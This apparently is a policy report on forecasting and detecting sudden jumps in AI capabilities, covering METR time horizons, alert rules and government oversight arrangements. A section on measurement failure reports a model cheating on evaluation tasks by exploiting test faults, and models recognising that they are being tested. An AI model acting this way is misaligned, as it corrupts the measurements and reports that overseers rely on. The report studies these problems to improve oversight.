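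Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses what might have made the ten events so sudden. The table shows six of them.

| Event | What improved | Size of jump | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 years | A cable replaced ships |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | About 230 years | Germany may have put range before accuracy |
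| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 350 years | Planes could at last fly far enough |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 years | New physics and a huge investment |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years | A missile has to fly very fast to get that far |
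| New superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 years | A new class of materials |

The 1919 flight was a sudden jump only in the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909, but it could cover only a few hundred feet. Planes gradually became faster and flew further, but this didn't affect that record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. By then planes were about four times as fast as liners.

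Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted the missile's jump. A forecaster could do the same with an agent that keeps accounts well but can't log in to the bank's website. If its accounting and its use of websites are both improving steadily, the forecaster can estimate when it will be able to do the whole job, and how well, even while it still fails every test of the whole job.

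Nuclear weapons were much harder to foresee from the record of explosives. According to Grace, people seem not to have understood that such weapons were possible until it was already worth making an enormous effort to build them.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on an accelerating curve that fitted the earlier ships better. The dispute over the shape of METR's trend raises the same problem for AI.

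The study's rate of jumps can't be applied directly to AI, because the study counts only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress on the earlier trend. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about 250 million. Neither of the study's two AI trends had a ten-year jump. The best chess program was about four years ahead of trend in 2008, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was a few years ahead of its own short trend, though either lead would be extraordinary for a language model today.

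On an older page, AI Impacts called the arguments that advanced AI is especially prone to jumps "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Grace later concluded that jumps across technology in general were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The patterns she found may be more useful than the rate of jumps. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This fits the evidence that a single AI skill is more likely to jump than a broad index.

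Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but AI has at least one similar case, since reasoning models started from a higher level and improved faster. After a jump, a forecaster should therefore take the possibility of a faster trend more seriously.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

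The arguments Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had seen for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 were too optimistic. Even METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, about 3.6 hours, is less than half that. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. At that rate, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's revised figure to about 18 hours by early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, horizons had doubled about every 115 days, much faster than Greenblatt expected.

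He also misjudged how much progress would vary between kinds of software work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says he had expected the horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be about 20, and he considers well over 100 plausible. Even an accurate forecast of average progress could have missed this difference between tasks.

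The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. In a January 2026 forecast, Ajeya Cotra allowed for signs of faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February. Cotra guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but other results also suggested a long horizon. METR's set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would have taken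 a person weeks or months.

Cotra also saw a reason the horizon might grow faster as tasks got longer. A person debugging a program for an hour can't easily hand half the work to someone else, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide. For example, one person could build a shop's checkout page while another builds its stock system. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might manage projects of almost any length by dividing the work. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because someone still has to divide the project well, and planning a six-month project in enough detail might itself take two months.

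METR's November measurements suggest that her January median was too low. If GPT-6 Astra had a 40-hour horizon in early September and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the best models passed 24 hours around mid-June, about six months earlier than she forecast in January. At that pace, horizons would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, which is below her March guess but much closer to it than to her January median.

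This result is provisional. METR notes that its choice of tasks often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, so GPT-6 Astra's true horizon could be as short as 20 hours or as long as 80. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also used different tasks from the earlier estimates, which can change a horizon even if the model stays the same. Newsroom America reports that METR had added tasks far longer than those in its original set, and more open-ended ones.

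### The record of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a year of predicted progress takes about a year and a half.

The result varied widely between measures. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model actually reached 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

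For time horizons, the forecast's accuracy depends on which version is used. Progress on METR's 80% horizon was 66% as fast as the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as the typical run among those from the underlying model that matched the scenario's overall speed.

The group's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for one milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only slight changes and estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

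METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. Such a large contribution had looked very unlikely under their own model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

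Several calculations support the new forecast, putting the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of them assume that some recent trend at Anthropic will continue, so they provide less support than the same number of independent calculations would.

The earliest date comes from the group's old model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate and looked at when those runs reached the milestone. Few runs had such a large speed-up by November, so the ones they kept were among the most extreme. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. The group hasn't worked out why the model was wrong.

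Like Greenblatt, the group overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. Both had good information, but only a few leading models come out each year, so one or two ordinary or strong releases can make progress seem to slow down or speed up.

### Looking for smoother signals

A sudden jump in a test score may hide gradual improvement, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed. Forecasters can look for this improvement by scoring the same work differently.

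The simplest way to see a jump coming is to give partial credit. RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did so well, gives graded scores, but METR counts each run only as a success or a failure when it calculates time horizons. Suppose success requires a score of 1.0. If successive models score 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, the success rate could go from 0% to 100% in one release while the score rises by 0.2 each time. Part of Opus 4.6's apparent jump could have arisen this way.

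Partial credit can also mislead. An agent that gathers all the figures for a report but never writes it might earn 80% of the marks, even though it produced nothing usable.

Another method is to let the model try each task many times. Suppose five successive models succeed on 0.1%, 0.4%, 1.6%, 6.4% and 25.6% of attempts. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, a tester would expect about 0, 0, 1, 3 and 13 successes, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. With 1,000 attempts at each task, the first model would succeed about 50 times and the second about 200 times, so the tester would see the fourfold improvement long before the model was useful.

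A 200-step run of Opus 4.6 on the Odysseys web tasks costs about $5, and at that price testing one model this way would cost $250,000. The method also requires a cheap way to recognise the rare successes, so it suits code, security and mathematics better than business advice. And if a model lacks a skill the task requires, all 1,000 attempts may fail. For example, the agent that had not learned that it must hold the apple while heating it would have gained little from trying again.

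Language models also assign a probability to each possible answer, which can show progress before the answer changes. For example, on a multiple-choice question, four successive models might give the right answer probabilities of 10%, 18%, 28% and 36%, and one tempting wrong answer 60%, 50%, 38% and 30%. If each model picks the most likely answer, the first three are wrong and the fourth is right. Someone who had plotted the first three models' probabilities could have predicted the change.

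This method is harder to use for workflows. An agent can fix a program in thousands of acceptable ways, so a tester has no single right answer whose probability they can track.

### Predicting from a general index

A forecaster can also predict a model's score on one test from a measure of its general ability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The researchers assumed that the leading models' ratings rise in a straight line over time, and that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve as ratings rise:

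rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula, and c, d, e and f are numbers estimated from past results.

To check the method, the researchers fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones on six tests. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the date. Using a summary of each model's other test results reduced the error to 8.2 points, but the researchers used ratings for their forecasts because almost all leading models had them. Some of these trial predictions covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

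Pimpale and colleagues then forecast agents' scores for January 2026, both with a simple harness and with the best available ones. The harness made a large difference even for the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62% with the best public one.

The formula predicted a top score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best harnesses. The AI Futures Project reports that the actual score at the end of 2025 was 81% and that people in a forecasting survey had predicted 88%, so the formula was about as accurate as they were.

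They also predicted that the top score would reach 90% around March 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so the date was almost exactly right. But this success is less impressive than it looks, because the method predicted a gradual rise. The top score was six points below the forecast at the end of 2025, and Mythos Preview then made up the gap in one jump. The test's faulty problems also make any score above about 84% doubtful.

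Pimpale and colleagues underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of security skills. They expected the top score to be 66% in January 2026 and to reach 90% that December. Their 95% interval for reaching 90% began in April, and by about then the top score was already 100%. The comparison is rough because testers run Cybench in different ways, but the error of about eight months is similar to Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead in security.

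The forecast for RE-Bench was a January score of 0.73, where 1 matches a human expert. METR's later results for these tasks count successes and failures rather than giving scores on this scale, so they can't be used to grade the forecast.

A newer attempt used a general index to predict time horizons. Before METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, a forecaster added several recent tests to Epoch AI's index and compared the results with METR's horizons for eight earlier models. After adjusting for developers' habit of publishing their best scores, the forecaster guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6. Followers on social media guessed 7.9 hours on average. Both guesses were below METR's estimate of about 12 hours but well inside its wide interval.

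The calculation was also unstable. It first placed Opus 4.6 far above OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because of one test of visual puzzles. After Google published results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, that test looked easier, and GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead. This kind of prediction can save weeks of testing, but it gives little advance warning because it needs a new model's scores on other tests, which usually aren't available until the model is out.

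David Owen found that computing power could predict language models' average performance across many tasks but not their performance on individual ones, according to Pimpale and colleagues. This seriously limits forecasting if jumps are most likely in individual skills.

### Which jumps give warning?

Forecasters have the best chance of predicting a jump when it comes from a known trend crossing a threshold. If a firm will let an agent work alone once it succeeds 95% of the time, and the error rate has been halving every few months, the firm can estimate when that will happen to within perhaps half a year. It can do the same for a jump that depends on one missing skill, if someone measures that skill separately.

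Knowing about a developer's spending helps less. Greenblatt knew that developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but the very large jump this might have caused didn't happen. Outsiders also often don't know how large a training run was. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025, but it was extremely uncertain.

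A new training method is harder still to foresee, because past results contain no information about it. Pimpale and colleagues warned that most of their data came from models developed before reasoning training, so progress might be faster than they predicted. Forecasters can start to estimate the new trend once the first model trained with the new method appears, but by then any initial jump has already happened.

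If a developer keeps a model internal, outsiders can miss a jump even after it has happened. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, anyone forecasting from public scores would still have treated Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's best model.

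## How should policymakers track jumps?

When a jump gives no warning, a government's best option is to detect it quickly. That requires measurements that would show a jump, a rule for deciding when a result is unusual, and access to models before their public release.

### What to measure

A short list of measurements would deal with most of the problems that have made past jumps hard to judge:

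1. Time horizons at 80% success and higher, as well as at 50%. A benefits office can't rely on an agent that gets half its cases wrong.
2. Success on a fixed set of whole workflows, partly secret and with plenty of jobs that current models fail. A fixed set keeps scores comparable, secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, and hard jobs leave room for a jump to show.
3. Results at several spending levels and with the best available harness. A test on a small budget can understate what a well-funded user could do.
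4. Repeated runs of each job. They separate chance failures from jobs the agent can never do, and they can uncover rare successes before an ability becomes useful.
5. Use in real work, such as the share of agents' output that staff accept unchanged. This can show that a model has crossed a threshold that matters to an office but to no test.
6. Results for internal models. Without these, outsiders may learn of a jump weeks after a developer's own staff.

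The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's 12-hour horizon for early 2026, but cautions that this figure reflects partial reliability on one type of task and doesn't imply the same independence in real work. This is a reason to track the higher success levels.

Confirming a very high success rate takes many test runs. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). A tester who wants to be 95% sure that an agent is at least that reliable therefore needs about 300 successes in a row, whereas 14 are enough to show 80%. A government could test for 80% success on every job and for 99% only on a few short ones, such as sending letters to the right department.

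For the workflows, it could collect 200 jobs its staff have already done, such as checking a planning application against local rules or tracing a missing pension payment. It might publish 40 of them to show what the test is like and keep the other 160 secret. If the two groups are equally hard and a model scores 70% on the published jobs but 45% on the secret ones, it has probably trained on something close to the published jobs.

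With 200 jobs and a success rate of 40%, chance alone could move the score by about seven percentage points either way. That equals just over a month of progress at the pace of the freelance scores up to September 2026. With 50 jobs, the error would equal about two and a half months of progress, which is as large as some of the disputed jumps.

A model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer may be able to read every secret job the tester sends. To protect them, the tester needs either an agreement that the developer won't store or train on this material, or a copy of the model on a computer the tester controls.

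The harness and budget can matter more than the model. R&D World reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when working alone and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to other agents. The previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 88.0, so changing the set-up added almost four times as many points as changing the model.

To separate the two effects, a tester can run both the old and the new model with both harnesses. An invented example shows why all four results are useful:

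| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

Of the 40-point increase from 30% to 70%, the new model adds 10 points by itself, the new harness adds 15 by itself, and the remaining 15 appear only when the two are combined. Someone who saw only the 30% and the 70% might credit the new model with all 40 points.

Testing at several budgets also shows sudden drops in cost. If a new model matches its predecessor's best score for a tenth of the price, a gang using it for fraud can make ten times as many attempts for the same money, even though the top score hasn't changed.

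Data on real use are the least developed of these measures. When agents were much weaker, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET described the ability to assess agents' capabilities and effects as very limited, and recommended collecting data on what agents do in the world. For example, a tax office could record how many of an agent's draft letters staff send unchanged, how long they spend correcting the rest, and which kinds of letter they no longer check. These records would lag behind improvements in capability, but they would show which improvements had changed people's work.

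### An illustrative alert rule

A tester who examines every new score will eventually find a surprising one, so it helps to decide in advance what counts as an alarm. In an illustrative example, a tester measures how many months ahead of trend each leading model is, with random errors that have a standard deviation of two months, roughly the uncertainty in METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Twenty leading models appear each year, and the tester raises an alarm when one measures at least four months ahead.

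If every model is really on trend, a false alarm needs an upward error of at least two standard deviations. About 2.3% of errors are that large, so the tester can expect

20 × 0.023 = 0.46 false alarms a year

or about one every two years.

If the pace of progress doubles, models gain an extra month on the old trend every month, so their true lead reaches the alarm level after four months. Errors will often set off the alarm a little sooner. With a new model every 18 days, the chance of an alarm within three months is nearly 60%. The tester must keep comparing models with the old trend line throughout.

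A different alarm level trades false alarms against missed jumps:

| Alarm level | False alarms | Chance of an alarm for a model truly five months ahead | Time for a doubled pace to reach the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | About 3 a year | 93% | 2 months |
| 3 months | About 1.3 a year | 84% | 3 months |
| 4 months | One every 2 years | 69% | 4 months |
| 5 months | One every 8 years | 50% | 5 months |
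| 6 months | One every 37 years | 31% | 6 months |

The best level for triggering an alarm depends on how officials respond to it. Three false alarms a year may be acceptable if each leads only to a week of extra tests, but one every two years may be too many if officials respond by delaying a product that hospitals are waiting for.

A second measure can improve both sides of this trade. Suppose it has errors of the same size, and the tester raises an alarm only when both measures put a model at least two months ahead. Used alone at that level, either measure would give about three false alarms a year. If their errors are independent, the two rarely mislead at the same time:

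20 × 0.159 × 0.159 ≈ 0.5 false alarms a year

This is about the same rate as for one measure with a four-month alarm level. But the pair would detect a five-month jump 87% of the time instead of 69%, and if the pace doubled, it would reach the alarm level after two months instead of four.

Much of this advantage disappears if the two measures tend to be wrong together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the same pair would give about two false alarms a year, four times as many. The errors of two software tests could easily be this correlated. If a developer trains a model on problems like those in both tests, both scores rise, and the second seems to confirm the first.

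An index full of coding tests would therefore be a poor complement to time horizons. Freelance projects graded by people would be better, because training on work that a program can check is likely to inflate time horizons more than it inflates the human grades.

Jumps in single skills are also hard to track. A broad index may miss them, but a tester who watches ten skills separately has ten chances of a false alarm with every model. If the errors are independent, the four-month rule would give between four and five false alarms a year. To get back to one every two years, the tester would have to raise the alarm level to about 5.7 months, and would then usually miss a five-month jump.

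The rule also has to specify which trend a new model is compared with. Mythos Preview would have set off the four-month alarm if compared with earlier Claude models, but only in security if compared with the whole field. Someone who chose the comparison after seeing the results could have justified either conclusion. Publishing the tests, the trend line and the list of models in advance would prevent this.

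### When the measurement fails

In June 2026, METR couldn't produce a dependable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a prohibited method. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. If leading models had kept to the 131-day trend from Claude Opus 4.5, the best horizon in late June would have been about 15 hours. Policymakers can use this trend to convert METR's results into months.

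| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | About 2 months behind |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | Nearly 10 months ahead |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | At least 18 months ahead |

The same runs could therefore show either a slightly disappointing model or the largest jump on record, depending on how METR counts cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, but this understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the 95% interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

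METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research. It based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are useful evidence, but the trend can't help rule out a jump, because a jump is a departure from the trend.

An alert rule therefore needs a separate result for "no dependable reading". If testers treat a failed measurement as no alarm, a model could avoid the alarm by cheating. Testers could instead repair the faults, run the tasks again, and publish the result under each way of scoring cheating. They should also give every model the same instructions, since METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

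Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December that, in 96% of its alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested.

Testers also depend on what developers let them see and publish. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

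### What governments can see

Governments have built or proposed several ways to track AI progress. The table shows when each could reveal a jump, as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | When it could reveal a jump | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD capability indicators | After release, if the jump is large | The public |
| OECD and UK scenarios for 2030 | Not at all | No one |
| UK AI Security Institute | Before release, if the developer gives it access | The Institute |
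| EU code of practice | Around the time of release | Regulators |
| California's frontier AI law | After release, and occasionally before | The public after release, state officials before |
| US pre-release access | Before release | Federal officials |
| White House audit commitments | No set time | The companies and their auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Depends on when outside verifiers test | Verifiers and the regulator |
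| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Before release | Verifiers and the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Before a company uses the model itself | Government testers |

#### Indicators and scenarios

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published nine trial indicators that compare AI with human abilities such as language, creativity and social interaction. Each indicator has five levels, and AI at the highest level matches all aspects of the human ability. Where no good test exists, experts judge which level AI has reached.

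These indicators are too slow and coarse to detect most jumps. The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all later agents. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but even up-to-date ratings would not show a moderate jump. If AI normally takes two years to rise one level, a jump equal to five months of normal progress is only about a fifth of a level.

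The OECD's capability levels are better suited to tracking thresholds, because AI reaches a level only when it performs robustly at that level. The OECD also planned a monthly survey of experts and a study of research that might lead to breakthroughs. These could provide earlier signals about skills that have few good tests, such as social judgement.

Scenarios serve a different purpose. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published five others after working with the AI Security Institute. Progress slows in two of these and continues in another two. In the fifth, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work by 2030.

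The UK scenarios include no probabilities and leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. They can't detect a jump, but they can help a department decide in advance how to respond, which makes an alarm much more useful. The ministry that needs twelve months to rebuild its identity checks could test whether its plan would work in the Take-Off scenario. If not, it could order the slowest parts now, or agree on a temporary return to face-to-face checks.

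#### Access before release

The UK's AI Security Institute can detect a jump early if the developer provides the model in time, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. The main US testing agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable change in the Trump administration's attitude after Mythos Preview was announced in April. Officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Lawfare later described a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

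Thirty days' notice would be enough to find many jumps before the public could use the model, though the developer would still know first. For Mythos Preview, officials would have received that notice on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version.

The government soon intervened after release as well. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

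Outsiders learn little from this system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Federal officials might know about a jump weeks before a model's release, while state governments, hospitals and foreign allies still rely on old forecasts.

#### Disclosure in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a more public approach. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover models that only the company's employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When a developer releases a model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessments. Those results could show a jump in a dangerous skill, but only once the model has been released.

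Under the law, policymakers are most likely to get earlier notice from the assessments of internal use. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A quarterly report would have had a less than even chance of falling within the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. The summary covers catastrophic risk, so a jump in bookkeeping or software repair might not appear in it.

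The public wouldn't see it either. According to Plural Policy's digest of the law, developers submit these summaries confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Critics also doubt that California can check the information it receives. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

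In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see the law more favourably, as a way to gather evidence before the state commits to stricter rules. They argue that acting too early could entrench poor policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. But they too want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their approach suits a jump that unfolds over a year better than one that arrives in a single model.

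In Europe, more of the information goes directly to officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, which requires disclosures to regulators. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. The code asks signatories to report on a powerful model's risks to the EU's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. These reports could reveal a jump at about the time of release, but European officials might not know about a model that an American company uses only internally.

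CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Test results are more useful for detecting jumps, however, because they can help show how close a company's models are to having a dangerous capability, while a framework describes what the company intends to do about one.

#### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

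These commitments are voluntary, and none sets a deadline for auditors to finish. Even if a model's capabilities jump during an audit, nothing requires that anyone outside the company learn of it within a month. The commitments also concern safety controls, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its procedures without comparing its newest model with the capability trend.

The White House AI task force, which brokered these dates, must also report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A single report could set a baseline, but tracking jumps requires measuring each new leading model.

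ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate in September to require independent audits and to have models examined before companies use them internally. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. Many governments share the aim, but Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of such audits.

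#### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals, none of which has passed, would replace these voluntary arrangements with law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and leave evaluation to independent verification organisations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which would have required audits, incident reports and a published account of each model. Whether such a law revealed a jump in time would depend on when the verifiers tested the models. The MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing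 an advanced model, so the regulator should learn of a jump before the public can use the model.

The SAFE AI Act would give policymakers the earliest view of a jump, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. If it had been in force, the evaluators should have seen Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff started using it. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, which would require measuring that growth. The sponsors' outline also includes incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

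The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Until then, officials would lack the evaluators who could best tell them which models were dangerous. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow about 18-fold in that period.

The bills also divide over who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a supporter of the original FRONTIER Act quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, and that competing private verifiers could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers. A single tester would also make jumps easier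 to track, since scores from several verifiers with different harnesses would be hard to place on one trend line.

### The case against acting on alarms

Many alarms would be false. Under the illustrative rule, real jumps of five months set off the alarm 69% of the time, while models on trend produce about one false alarm every two years. If one such jump happens each year, about six in ten alarms will be real. If one happens every four years, fewer than three in ten will be real, and a government that restricted a model after every alarm would be wrong most of the time.

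Restrictions do harm even when the jump is real. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days in June, long enough to disrupt a firm that had just built its accounts around one of them. Delay can also reduce safety. A model unusually good at finding software flaws helps the people who repair them, so holding it back gives them less time to use it before attackers have something similar.

Testing also needs staff. If examining a model takes a team three weeks, examining 20 leading models a year would take 60 weeks, more than one team can do. Releases also come in clusters, and if three models came out in one month, meeting a 30-day limit would take three teams. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a pre-release check would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

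Officials who raise an alarm about a new hacking skill may have good reason to keep the details private, but then outsiders can't check whether they chose a sensible trend line or whether the model cheated. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic caused the same problem on a smaller scale. A government could publish the size of the lead, the type of skill and the method of calculation while withholding the tasks.

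Early access also concentrates power. Officials who learn what AI can do months before others could use that knowledge for surveillance or cyberattacks, or favour one company by delaying its rival. A power to block models based on secret measurements would be especially easy to abuse. Courts, legislators and an independent reviewer with access to the data would offer some protection.

Weak oversight leaves that power with developers instead. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. If a company writes the rules and holds the only measurements, it can decide whether anyone hears about a jump.

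Developers might also evade alarms that carry automatic penalties. A developer whose model is six months ahead of trend could release a weaker version that is three months ahead, keep the full one for its own staff, and avoid triggering the four-month rule. Testing internal models would make this harder to hide, but the developer would still have a reason to hold scores down.

These objections are much stronger against restricting a model than against investigating it. After an alarm, testers could repeat the measurement on secret jobs within two weeks, then warn the departments whose plans depend on that skill. Any decision to restrict the model should rest on direct evidence of danger, such as a completed attack on a realistic network. Distance from the trend doesn't measure danger, because a model can be dangerous while exactly on trend or harmless while a year ahead at proving theorems.
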